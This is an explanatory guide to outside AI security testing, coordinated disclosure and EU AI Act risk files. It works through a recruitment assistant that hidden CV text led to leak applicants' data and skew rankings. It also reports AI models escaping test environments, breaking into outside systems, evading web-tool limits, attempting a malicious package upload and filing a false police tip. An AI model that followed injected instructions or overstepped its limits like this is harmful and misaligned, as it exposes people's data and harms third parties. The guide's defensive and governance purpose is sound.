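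Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the terms. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI wasn't giving the promised access and had reduced the scope to part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) also reports the reply from OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were continuing. Chen said the assessors could examine the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo lacks something essential or the two sides are still negotiating. A public log of requests and answers, like the one Transluce promises, would settle most of the dispute.

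### Is a paid audit a show of security?

In 2024, two years before their experiment on testers' instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether red teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet or security theater". They found that people used "red teaming" to describe very different activities, and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to theatre.

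Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the November programme because OpenAI approves evaluators' staff in many cases, can limit which employees they talk to and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm most of these facts. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to team size: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and regards the findings as those of a pilot.

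Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. If so, an audit of that risk depends on the auditor's judgement, however good the access. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model won't turn against its developer, but a weak one to the October test, where anyone can open an e-mail and see whether it contains a stranger's salary.

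*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement, because internal teams know their systems and how they were built. The small company's database engineer, for example, could explain in five minutes which permissions the assistant uses. The engineer could also rerun the attacks an hour after a fix, while an outside firm might have no testers free for three weeks.

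In-house testing also protects secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that outside testers could leak what they learn or take it to competitors, and that even the word probabilities available through grey-box access can help someone work out a model's size and design. They think companies can largely control these risks with measures already used in other industries, such as reading rooms, access logs and accounts that expire. For a small vendor, the extra work may be a bigger obstacle than the risk of a leak.

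But people who know a system also make assumptions about it. The engineer who gave the assistant access to all 4,000 files presumably thought that was safe, so would be unlikely to start a test there. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence describes a simpler problem in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, which is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

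Under the Forum's categories, outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its claims with different methods, or supply skills it lacks. Supplying skills is useful but adds little independence. Goodfire's work at OpenAI seems to be of this kind, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Confirmation costs the least of the three. The small company could sensibly divide the work by running its monthly attacks itself and paying an outsider for two days to repeat 40 of them, check how the judging model graded the rest, and look most closely at results near the 5% limit. It could then reserve the full outside test, with new attacks, for a new model or permission.

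A company misleads readers when it advertises a narrow outside test as a broad one. Mother Jones criticises an earlier investigation of OpenAI, carried out after the company's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Much of this comes from their own report, and it lets readers decide how much weight to give the conclusions. A report can also easily state that no important information was redacted, if that is true. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, begins by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

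### Settling the terms before the test

Most of the disputes above are about terms the two sides left vague. The rules of engagement should define those terms before testing starts, because after a serious finding both sides know whom each clause favours.

The first part lists the systems testers may attack and the dates of the test. The large developer should agree to it too, or its abuse filters may suspend the testers' accounts halfway through. The testers get accounts that expire on the last day, with no more access than the test needs. If they come across a real person's file, they stop, phone a named employee and keep no copy. One person at the company answers their questions, so they don't lose two of their ten days waiting for a password.

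The second part covers the report. For the recruitment assistant it might say that:

- the fee is due whatever the testers find;
- the company has ten working days to correct factual errors in the draft;
- it can remove passwords, personal data and working attack texts, and nothing else;
- the testers decide on findings and severity, and can state that the company removed something and whether it mattered;
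- the testers can publish their summary when the fix is out or after 60 days, whichever comes first;
- a board member who didn't commission the test decides disputes about access.

Uninvited researchers who find a flaw have no such agreement and need other protection. An invited firm can negotiate. If the company refuses the fourth clause, the firm should say so in the report or turn down the job.

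## What to publish, what to withhold, and when

An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an AI tool can keep quiet, tell the developer or make it public. Telling only the developer gives it a chance to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, but also lets it delay the fix for years. The software industry's usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and agrees on a publication date with the developer.

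### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher with a trial account, and not the hired testers, had found RA-2026-07, the flaw that let the recruitment assistant e-mail other applicants' salary histories to an outsider. Disclosure could have gone like this:

1. On 14 October the researcher writes to the security contact on the small company's website, attaches the CV and the e-mail it produced, and gives the product version and the number of attempts. The researcher stops after one leak, because a second would prove little more.
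2. The company acknowledges the report and repeats the attack. Because the hidden text works only some of the time, one failed try isn't enough to reject the report.
3. The company repairs the flaw in version 3.2, which it releases on 9 November. The researcher tries the attack again and looks for ways around the repair.
4. The company tells the others who need to know: the employers, the large developer whose model obeyed the hidden text, and perhaps the maker of the PDF converter.
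5. The company publishes an advisory that credits the researcher, who can then publish an account of the attack.

The fourth step sometimes has to come earlier. Employers could have protected applicants from the start by switching off automatic acknowledgements, so the company should tell them to do that as soon as it confirms the flaw. It needn't explain how the attack works. The advisory has to appear on the same day as version 3.2, because anyone with both versions can compare them and work out what changed. If the logs show that a real applicant's data got out, data protection law sets a separate deadline for telling the authority, whatever the researcher has agreed to.

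Rushing the third step can cause new problems, and Majumdar and colleagues recommend checking fixes for them. Version 3.2 removes invisible text from CVs. Scanning software often stores the words it recognises as an invisible layer behind the image, so a careless filter would leave some honest applicants with a blank CV.

### Why AI flaws strain the procedure

Coordinated disclosure works best for a bug in one product with one maker. But the sentence used in the white-text attack may work on every hiring tool that uses the same model, and possibly on tools that use other models. A researcher who tells only the small company leaves the other vendors' customers exposed. But if the researcher tells thirty vendors, any of them could leak the report, and the first to publish a fix will show attackers what to try on the others.

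The missing permission check could be fixed completely, but there is no complete fix for the model's tendency to follow instructions in CVs. If the researcher had promised to stay silent until the company fixed that tendency, the promise might never have expired. It makes more sense to tie publication to a calendar date or to the release of a measure that limits the damage.

Several companies may also each be responsible for part of a flaw. In the example, the large developer controls the model, the small company controls the permissions, and each employer chooses its own settings. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a larger case, in which the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting agents to tools. Some of the software came from Amazon Web Services, and the researchers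 reported no breach of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic can improve the protocol, but it can't update other companies' programs.

By late November 2026, fixes were out for the five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, while many of those it had reported privately still had none. The researchers may have chosen to publish those five because the fixes were ready, so the difference is not proof that publicity gets flaws fixed.

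A recent European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, covers some of these problems. Woolslayer (2026) summarises it in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, written for HackerOne, a company that sells disclosure programmes and AI red teaming. Under the standard, organisations that develop or operate AI systems must publish a clear policy on how to report vulnerabilities and how they will handle the reports. Developers must provide security updates where possible, notify the operators of affected systems, and plan for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in a model they can't easily update. For the recruitment assistant, the plan might be to switch to a mode in which it drafts e-mails but never sends them. Developers also need logs good enough for an investigation.

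The standard dates from late 2025, and Woolslayer expected national versions by late 2026. It isn't compulsory in itself, though Woolslayer thinks it will influence audits and purchasing. The "must" above therefore applies to companies that want to claim they meet the standard or whose customers insist on it.

### Three versions of one report

Anyone can read the public version of the report on the October test. Employers that use the assistant can get a longer version if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Only the company, the testers and whoever has to repair the flaws can see the rest, unless an authority, which has its own confidentiality duties, asks for it.

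To decide whether and when to publish a passage, the company can first ask how much work it would save an attacker. The fact that CVs can contain hidden instructions would save almost none, because applicants can read that in a newspaper. The exact wording of an instruction that works one time in four could save days. It also matters whether a fix exists and whether employers have installed it, since older versions remain vulnerable. If readers can protect themselves, the company should tell them about the flaw even before it is fixed, but they usually need to know only the protective step, not the attack.

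| Part of the report | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, versions, exclusions and testers | Public | Employers can check whether the test covers the product they use |
| Attack success rates, with attempts and safeguards | Public | A percentage doesn't show anyone how to attack |
| RA-2026-07: affected versions, impact and fix | Public from 9 November | Employers can install version 3.2 |
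| RA-2026-07: attack path | Public from 30 November | Employers have had three weeks to install it |
| RA-2026-08: manipulated CVs can rise in the ranking; 6 of 200 did | Public | No complete fix, but recruiters can read more CVs themselves |
| RA-2026-08: which kinds of visible text work best | Employers | Helps recruiters to spot manipulation, but would also help applicants to attempt it |
| Exact wording of successful attacks | Authority | The model still sometimes obeys them |
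| System prompt, source code and full logs | Authority | Useful for planning new attacks, and of little use to an employer |

A few hundred employers might receive the middle version, and one of them will eventually forward it to the wrong person. Trial accounts are a bigger problem, because an applicant who opens one is technically a customer and could receive it too. The company should send this version only to a named contact at an employer with a paid contract, and leave out anything that would do serious harm if it leaked.

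Rejected applicants bear the ranking risk but see only the public version. They can't do much with the figure of 6 in 200, apart from asking a recruiter to look at their CV again. But an employer can use it to decide against buying the assistant, and a works council can use it to object. If the company moved that figure to the confidential version because it was bad for sales, it would be protecting itself and not the applicants. If nobody can name an attacker who would benefit from a sentence and explain how, security isn't the reason for withholding it.

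For the most capable models, the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) provides for two versions of the Model Report. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the risk assessment results and protective measures in general terms, and providers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken those measures. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt from both the summary requirement and outside evaluation.

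The provider makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and "commercial information" is a much wider category than attack instructions. Measure 10.2 also doesn't provide for a version between the full report and the public summary. The small company needs to know more than the public does about how the model resists hidden instructions, so it should ask for those results in its contract.

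### The argument over early disclosure

Events in July 2026 are good evidence for publishing early. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three of them, Claude had got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic says the earliest incidents dated from April. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and published its findings a week later. A second Fortune (2026) article reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

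Without OpenAI's announcement, those intrusions could have stayed unknown to Anthropic and the victims for much longer. They occurred in three of 141,006 runs, so a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would not have read so many transcripts without knowing that such a failure was possible. It hardly needed the technical details of the flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited, which is an argument for announcing an incident early and publishing the details later.

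The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers, and AI has made this risk harder to weigh. Attackers with capable agents can turn a vague hint into a working attack sooner than before, so even a careful advisory helps them more. But the same agents can also find the flaw without a hint, so secrecy delays attackers less. This second effect seems stronger for widely used software, which many people are already searching for flaws. For the small company's own code, which few outsiders have reason to study, a few weeks of silence may still help a lot.

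Early accounts are also incomplete. Anthropic published its fuller analysis of the July incidents on 9 September, six weeks after the first report. The company identified two recurring problems: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The most worrying case was Mythos 5's effort to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Readers in July lacked this analysis but could already check their own systems and tests. Companies can address most of this objection by marking the first report as preliminary and giving a date for the next one.

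The effect on incentives is harder to deal with. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Whatever a court decides, lawyers at other companies will have noticed that the lawsuit followed the publicity. A company that hides an incident avoids both unless somebody finds out. The Code includes a recital, meant to reassure signatories, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a recital in a voluntary code doesn't bind a court.

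### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October Anthropic had to decide how much to publish about other organisations' weaknesses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed tokens or fees to reach data, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

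Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script that would return any file on the server, read the script's code, and used a flaw in it to run the calculations on the server.

Anthropic left most of the organisations unnamed and shortened its descriptions, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing their flaws. Withholding this information seems right for the university, since an attacker could use it and Anthropic can't repair the university's server. The security reason is weaker for the forms, because anyone can already fill in a public form, so the organisations' request is the better justification there.

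The Philadelphia police chose to make their own statement about a false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5. On 18 July the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a police page about an unsolved homicide. It used the tip form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions barred logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

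The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The delay was 81 days, 72 before the discovery and nine after it.

The 72-day delay was a monitoring failure. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that Anthropic's review began with cybersecurity evaluations meant to run without internet access, and only later expanded to tests on live websites. A rule requiring disclosure within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward by only eight days. The small company would have the same problem if it logged every outgoing e-mail but checked the logs only once a quarter.

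The nine days are harder to defend, even though they are a small part of the delay. ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified the police after finishing its technical checks, and gives the date as 8 October. (The police say the two sides met that day, which may explain the difference.) But the police didn't need to know why Claude had sent the tip. A two-line message on 28 September, giving the time of the submission and warning that it was false, would have been enough for them to find and discard it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the website had marked the tip as spam and no investigator had seen it, but that the police confirmed this only after Anthropic contacted them.

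After Anthropic published its report, a spokesperson for the US Federal Trade Commission wrote in a post that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). It is fair to demand that companies immediately warn the people directly affected. But Anthropic published its public account 11 days after the discovery, and an immediate one would probably have covered only one strange form submission, without the other cases that made the pattern visible.

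### Protection for people who report flaws

Anthropic found the false tip in its own records. Outsiders who look for flaws take a legal risk, because testing without permission can breach a product's terms of use or a computer crime law, even if the tester means well. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take action against people who follow its published rules. In March 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbours for good-faith researchers and standard reports for AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

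A standard form is useful because one flaw may affect several companies. Besides the version, conditions and results that any finding needs, the form should list the other products on which the attack works, the companies that already know about it, and any real person's data that the test exposed. Vendors could then at least see that they share a flaw and agree on one publication date.

Developers and standards bodies have since moved some way on legal protection. Woolslayer advises companies preparing for the ETSI standard to put safe-harbour wording in their disclosure policies. Measure 3.5 of the Code goes further for the most capable models. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing them. An exception again covers models that count as similarly safe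 or safer. Signatories also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and blocking an account would presumably be the technical kind. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

- they don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the provider allows it;
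- they don't deliberately access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law permits;
- they don't deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers public safety or security;
- they don't use their findings to threaten anyone, though publishing on an agreed schedule doesn't count as a threat;
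- they follow the provider's public disclosure procedure.

Under that procedure, the provider can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. The period runs from the report rather than the fix, which suits flaws that may never be fixed. An exception allows more time where it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A jailbreak that works on nearly everything and has no fix could easily fall under that exception, so the most serious findings may be delayed the longest.

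The promise protects the evaluators who get access under Measure 3.5, but probably not a student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account. A provider also can't promise anything on behalf of a prosecutor or another company. The Code contains no standard form for flaw reports.

The small company isn't bound by Measure 3.5, but it could borrow most of the conditions for its own policy:

> You may test the recruitment assistant with a trial account and invented applicants. Please don't overload it. If you reach a real person's data, stop, tell us and delete what you have. We will reply within three working days and tell you within ten whether we could repeat the attack. You may publish when we release a fix or 30 working days after your report, whichever comes first. If you follow these rules, we won't sue you, report you to the police or close your account. We can't make this promise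 for the company that supplies our model or for the employers that use our product.

The last sentence may be the most important one for researchers to read, although they will like it least. The small company can reduce the problem by asking the large developer to accept the policy in writing.

No policy protects a researcher from political attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic brought in a well-known bug hunter to help assess Amazon's concerns about the security of two of its models. The Trump administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and the dispute widened into one over whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

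### Anthropic and Cathedral

Disputes over what a researcher did can also arise under a published policy. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes two parts: one covers technical flaws in the company's systems, and the other, which is invitation-only, covers jailbreaks that defeat Claude's protections in general. In early October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used the programme to report that it had got into Anthropic's business systems.

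Cathedral's staff tried for several days to break in directly and failed. Their AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and information on salaries and job offers. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which also held contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights.

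Much of what followed was ordinary coordinated disclosure. Inc. Russia, citing a Washington Post story, reports that Cathedral notified the makers of the affected software, whose names remain secret for security reasons. Anthropic switched the services off and restored them only after the suppliers had confirmed the fixes. Anthropic has seen no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its activity inside the systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both could be right about Cathedral's conduct, since a team can open few files and still leave some of its steps out of the report. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access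 the same day. The word "some" suggests that Anthropic had to rely on Cathedral to learn about the rest.

Each side has something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming report can help it win business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong incentive to sound calm. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings, called them serious, and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. His opinion supports Cathedral's view that the flaw was important, but it doesn't show that Cathedral followed the rules.

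Measure 3.5 wouldn't have settled the matter, because it protects people who evaluate models, not people who enter a personnel database. Its condition on user data is still a useful standard. A list of file names would normally be enough to prove that an intruder could read salary records, so nobody would need to open them. If Cathedral's agents opened more than they needed to, "industry practice" is a poor defence.

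The small company could prevent a similar quarrel by adding two sentences to its policy. The first would specify whether researchers may test connected software from other suppliers, whose owners haven't agreed to testing. The second would require anyone who uses AI agents to submit the agents' complete logs with the report. A human tester may forget a step, but an agent can record every command it runs, and the company could compare that record with its own.

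## How test results enter the risk file of a high-risk AI system

The small company can also use the complete logs it wants from outside researchers in its risk file. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks, test it as part of that work and keep the results in a file for the authorities. The recruitment assistant is a high-risk system, so the October test belongs in that file whether or not the company publishes anything.

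These duties start on 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 9, on risk management, but kept its steps. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording after last summer's changes. To show how the duties work, this example assumes they already applied in October 2026.

### The steps of Article 9

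The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. RA-2026-07, the leak of salary histories, clearly belongs on the list because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. RA-2026-08, the manipulated ranking, is less obvious because an honest applicant who loses an interview to a cheat is treated unfairly, but may not be discriminated against unless the manipulation pushes down people of a particular sex, age or origin. The small company should still list the manipulated ranking. Recruitment tools are high-risk because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods, so an authority would probably not accept leaving it out.

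The threat model is also relevant to the risk file because it includes attack paths that nobody has tested. For example, the October testers didn't attack the large developer's servers because a contract forbade it. Article 9 has no exception for risks that are difficult to test, but it does exclude risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A break-in at the large developer may be one of these. If the small company relies on that exclusion, it should record why.

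The next step is to estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hidden text in a CV mostly belongs under intended use, since the employer is using the assistant for its intended purpose. The recruiter who hides a request to drop every candidate over fifty inside a short story is misusing the assistant in a way the company could easily foresee.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An attack success rate is only part of that probability, because someone also has to attempt the attack. Suppose 1% of the 4,000 applicants, or 40 people, tried to extract other people's data from version 3.1. If they all used white text, which worked 24% of the time in the October test, there would be about ten leaks. If they spread their attempts evenly over the testers' eight techniques, there would be about one. The 1% is a guess,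 and the company should label it as one until it has better evidence. The converter in version 3.2, which removes invisible text, could help by also counting how many CVs contain any.

The number of attempts and their success rate can rise together. If someone posts a working text online, more applicants will try it and a larger share of them will succeed, so multiplying last month's averages for the two would understate the risk.

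After estimating the risks, the provider chooses measures in a set order. It first eliminates or reduces risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then adds protections against the risks it can't eliminate, and finally informs and, where appropriate, trains deployers. For the leak, the database check is a design measure. The warning that recruiters see beside a CV with invisible text is a protection, and advising recruiters to read more CVs themselves counts as information. A company that left the database open and only warned employers about it would have skipped the design step.

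This order exposes a weakness in the residual-risk statement that the managing director signed in November. The company rejected a fixed application form because it would inconvenience employers, although the form is technically feasible. The company could answer that a form with free-text fields would let in the same instructions, or that a form without them would make the ranking too crude to be useful. It could also argue that Article 9 requires "adequate" design and an appropriate balance between measures. These arguments may well succeed, but the statement doesn't include them, so an authority reading the file would find only the weaker reason, inconvenience to employers.

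The provider must then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The November statement covers only one hazard, so the provider still has to record a judgement on the whole system in the file. The Act sets no maximum level of residual risk, so the provider decides what is acceptable.

Testing must help the provider choose its measures, take place before the system goes on the market, and use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The company's 5% limit for manipulated CVs would not meet the last requirement for the November test, because the limit first appears in a statement written after the result of 6 in 200 was known. The company can use the limit for every later test. The file should therefore contain a dated test plan, so that nobody can suspect the company of setting a limit just above a result it already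 knew.

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. Six successes in 200 is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true rate could be above the 5% limit. The company needs a larger test to show that the true rate is below 5%. With 15 successes in 500, the observed rate would still be 3%, but the upper end of the interval would be 4.9%. The Act doesn't specify whether the observed rate or the upper end has to stay under the threshold. Using the upper end is safer, since a provider could otherwise pass by running a small test.

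Article 9 describes a continuous process, so the provider repeats the steps when new information arrives, including data from monitoring the product in use. The monthly attacks are therefore part of the process the law requires. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If an employer uses the assistant to hire sixteen-year-old apprentices, the provider has a reason to test it with their CVs, which are short and contain little work experience.

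### The duty to withstand attack

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the Act doesn't require an unbreakable system. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of attack or weakness.

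| Named in Article 15(5) | In the recruitment assistant | Evidence in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | False records of past hiring decisions | The reason for the exclusion: version 3.1 doesn't learn from such records |
| Model poisoning, through pre-trained components | Tampering with the model before the small company gets access to it | Whatever the large developer discloses |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Text in a CV that changes the ranking | RA-2026-08 and its test |
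| Confidentiality attacks | Text in a CV that extracts other people's files | RA-2026-07 and its retest |
| Model flaws | Obeying instructions in text the model should only read | The seven runs in the retest in which the model still requested other files |

The Act's list doesn't name prompt injection, but the list only gives examples of what the measures include, and the general duty already covers anyone who changes the output by exploiting a weakness. For the same reasons, it would be a poor defence to argue that a model built to follow instructions makes no mistake, in the Act's sense, when it follows a hidden one.

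The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply. It covers a job applicant, who may upload a CV but has no authority to reorder the shortlist. A recruiter who jailbreaks the assistant is an authorised user and may fall outside Article 15(5), but the attack still belongs in the file as foreseeable misuse under Article 9. A company that tested only against outsiders, because Article 15 mentions only them, would have an incomplete file.

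### What the documentation has to contain

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and the provider must keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include testing procedures, metrics, test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also describe its cybersecurity measures, explain why its metrics suit the system, describe the risk management process in detail and record relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

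The most demanding requirement in that list is to include all test reports. A public report can present the retest, which found no leaks in 300 attempts, and mention the October test in a sentence, but the file must contain both reports, including the embarrassing one. The signature also matters because it attaches a name to the result. If an automated platform wrote the findings, a person still has to read and sign them.

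The documentation has to demonstrate compliance with Article 15, so its description of cybersecurity should be more specific than the brief wording of Annex IV requires. A general statement that the company "uses industry-standard protections" might satisfy Annex IV, but it doesn't demonstrate that compliance. A useful description would explain where the database checks permissions, what the converter removes, and which of the two still works if the other fails.

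Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission has to create. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms, which the Act calls small mid-caps. The form may reduce the amount of writing, but companies that use it still have to test their systems.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market. Article 19 requires logs from everyday use to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Earlier versions of the assistant contained the same faulty code described in RA-2026-07, and if the company keeps its logs for only six months, a search for real leaks in October 2026 can go back only to April. Data protection law discourages keeping applicants' data for longer than necessary, but the company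 could keep a record of which files each e-mail drew on, without the contents.

Test logs are easier to keep, at least if the applicants in them are invented. Many small companies also don't survive for ten years. The Act leaves each member state to decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt.

### What employers must learn

Article 13 requires the small company to share some of its findings with deployers. The instructions for use must state the tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that employers can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that level, and circumstances of use or misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

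For version 3.2, the instructions might include this:

> Text in a CV can influence the ranking. In our November 2026 test, with default settings, 6 of 200 manipulated CVs rose by at least five places. The assistant warns you about invisible text, but not about manipulation in visible text, so we recommend also reading the CVs just below your cut-off. We did not test automatic rejection, so we ask you to leave it off. Versions before 3.2 need to be replaced because they can send one applicant's data to another.

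Employers could already get some of this information in the version of the report available under a confidentiality agreement. Under Article 13, they no longer have to request the information or sign such an agreement to learn of a known danger. The company can still withhold the wording of successful attacks.

It is less clear whether the instructions must contain the figure of 6 in 200. Article 15(3) expressly requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics, but has no equivalent requirement for cybersecurity. A provider could argue that "tested against prompt injection; some residual risk" is enough. That argument is hard to reconcile with the duty to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and such a sentence would be of little use to an employer.

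### When a finding becomes a duty to act

Under Article 20, a provider that "has reason to consider" that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. If a finding gives the provider such reason, renaming it an "observation" wouldn't remove that duty.

The company repaired RA-2026-07 in 26 days, which is quick for a proper repair but not immediate. It could comply by switching off automatic acknowledgements on the first day and telling employers why.

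Article 79 covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for such a product. If the system presents such a risk, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, even if nobody has been harmed. A flaw that lets any applicant collect other people's salary histories on default settings probably qualifies. The ranking flaw is a less clear case, and the company's main argument for not reporting it would be the signed statement that its risk is acceptable.

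This gives a nervous manager a reason to test less, since an undiscovered flaw doesn't trigger a letter. But Article 9 requires the testing, and a file with few test results will look bad if an applicant discovers the flaw first.

Article 73 applies once a serious incident has occurred. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include any breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, which is the category most likely to matter for a hiring tool. The October leaks were not serious incidents, because the salary histories belonged to invented people. If a search of the live logs showed that the assistant had sent out a real applicant's data, that would probably be a serious incident.

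It would then have to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it had established that the incident was linked, or reasonably likely to be linked, to the assistant. It would have to do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

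Before it has informed the authorities, the provider must also avoid altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Overwriting version 3.1 with a repaired version on the first evening could have that effect, so the company should save a copy of 3.1 with its settings and logs before it changes anything.

### One finding, followed through the file

The required file on RA-2026-07 is larger than the public report.

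| Provision | Entry for RA-2026-07 | Missing from the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2): identify and estimate | Hidden text can make the assistant disclose other applicants' files; assumed number of attackers, expected leaks and severity | The assumption about attackers and the calculation |
| Article 9(5): measures and residual risk | Database check and text filter; judgement on this hazard and on the whole system | The judgement on the whole system |
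| Article 9(8): thresholds | Highest acceptable leak rate, with the date on which the company set it | The dated test plan |
| Article 15(5): resilience | How the company prevents, detects and contains such an attack | Source code and filter rules |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: documentation | October report, November retest and all test logs, signed and dated | Logs, signatures and the exact wording of the 12 CVs |
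| Article 13: instructions for use | Affected versions, the update and the settings that the testers examined | Little, but the instructions must reach every employer |
| Article 18: retention | Both reports and the documentation for each version, for ten years | Any promise that the web page will stay online |
| Article 20: corrective action | Times at which the company learned of the flaw, switched off acknowledgements and informed employers and the authority | The letter to the authority |
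| Article 73: serious incidents | Search of the live logs for real leaks, and a report if there were any | The search, if it found nothing |

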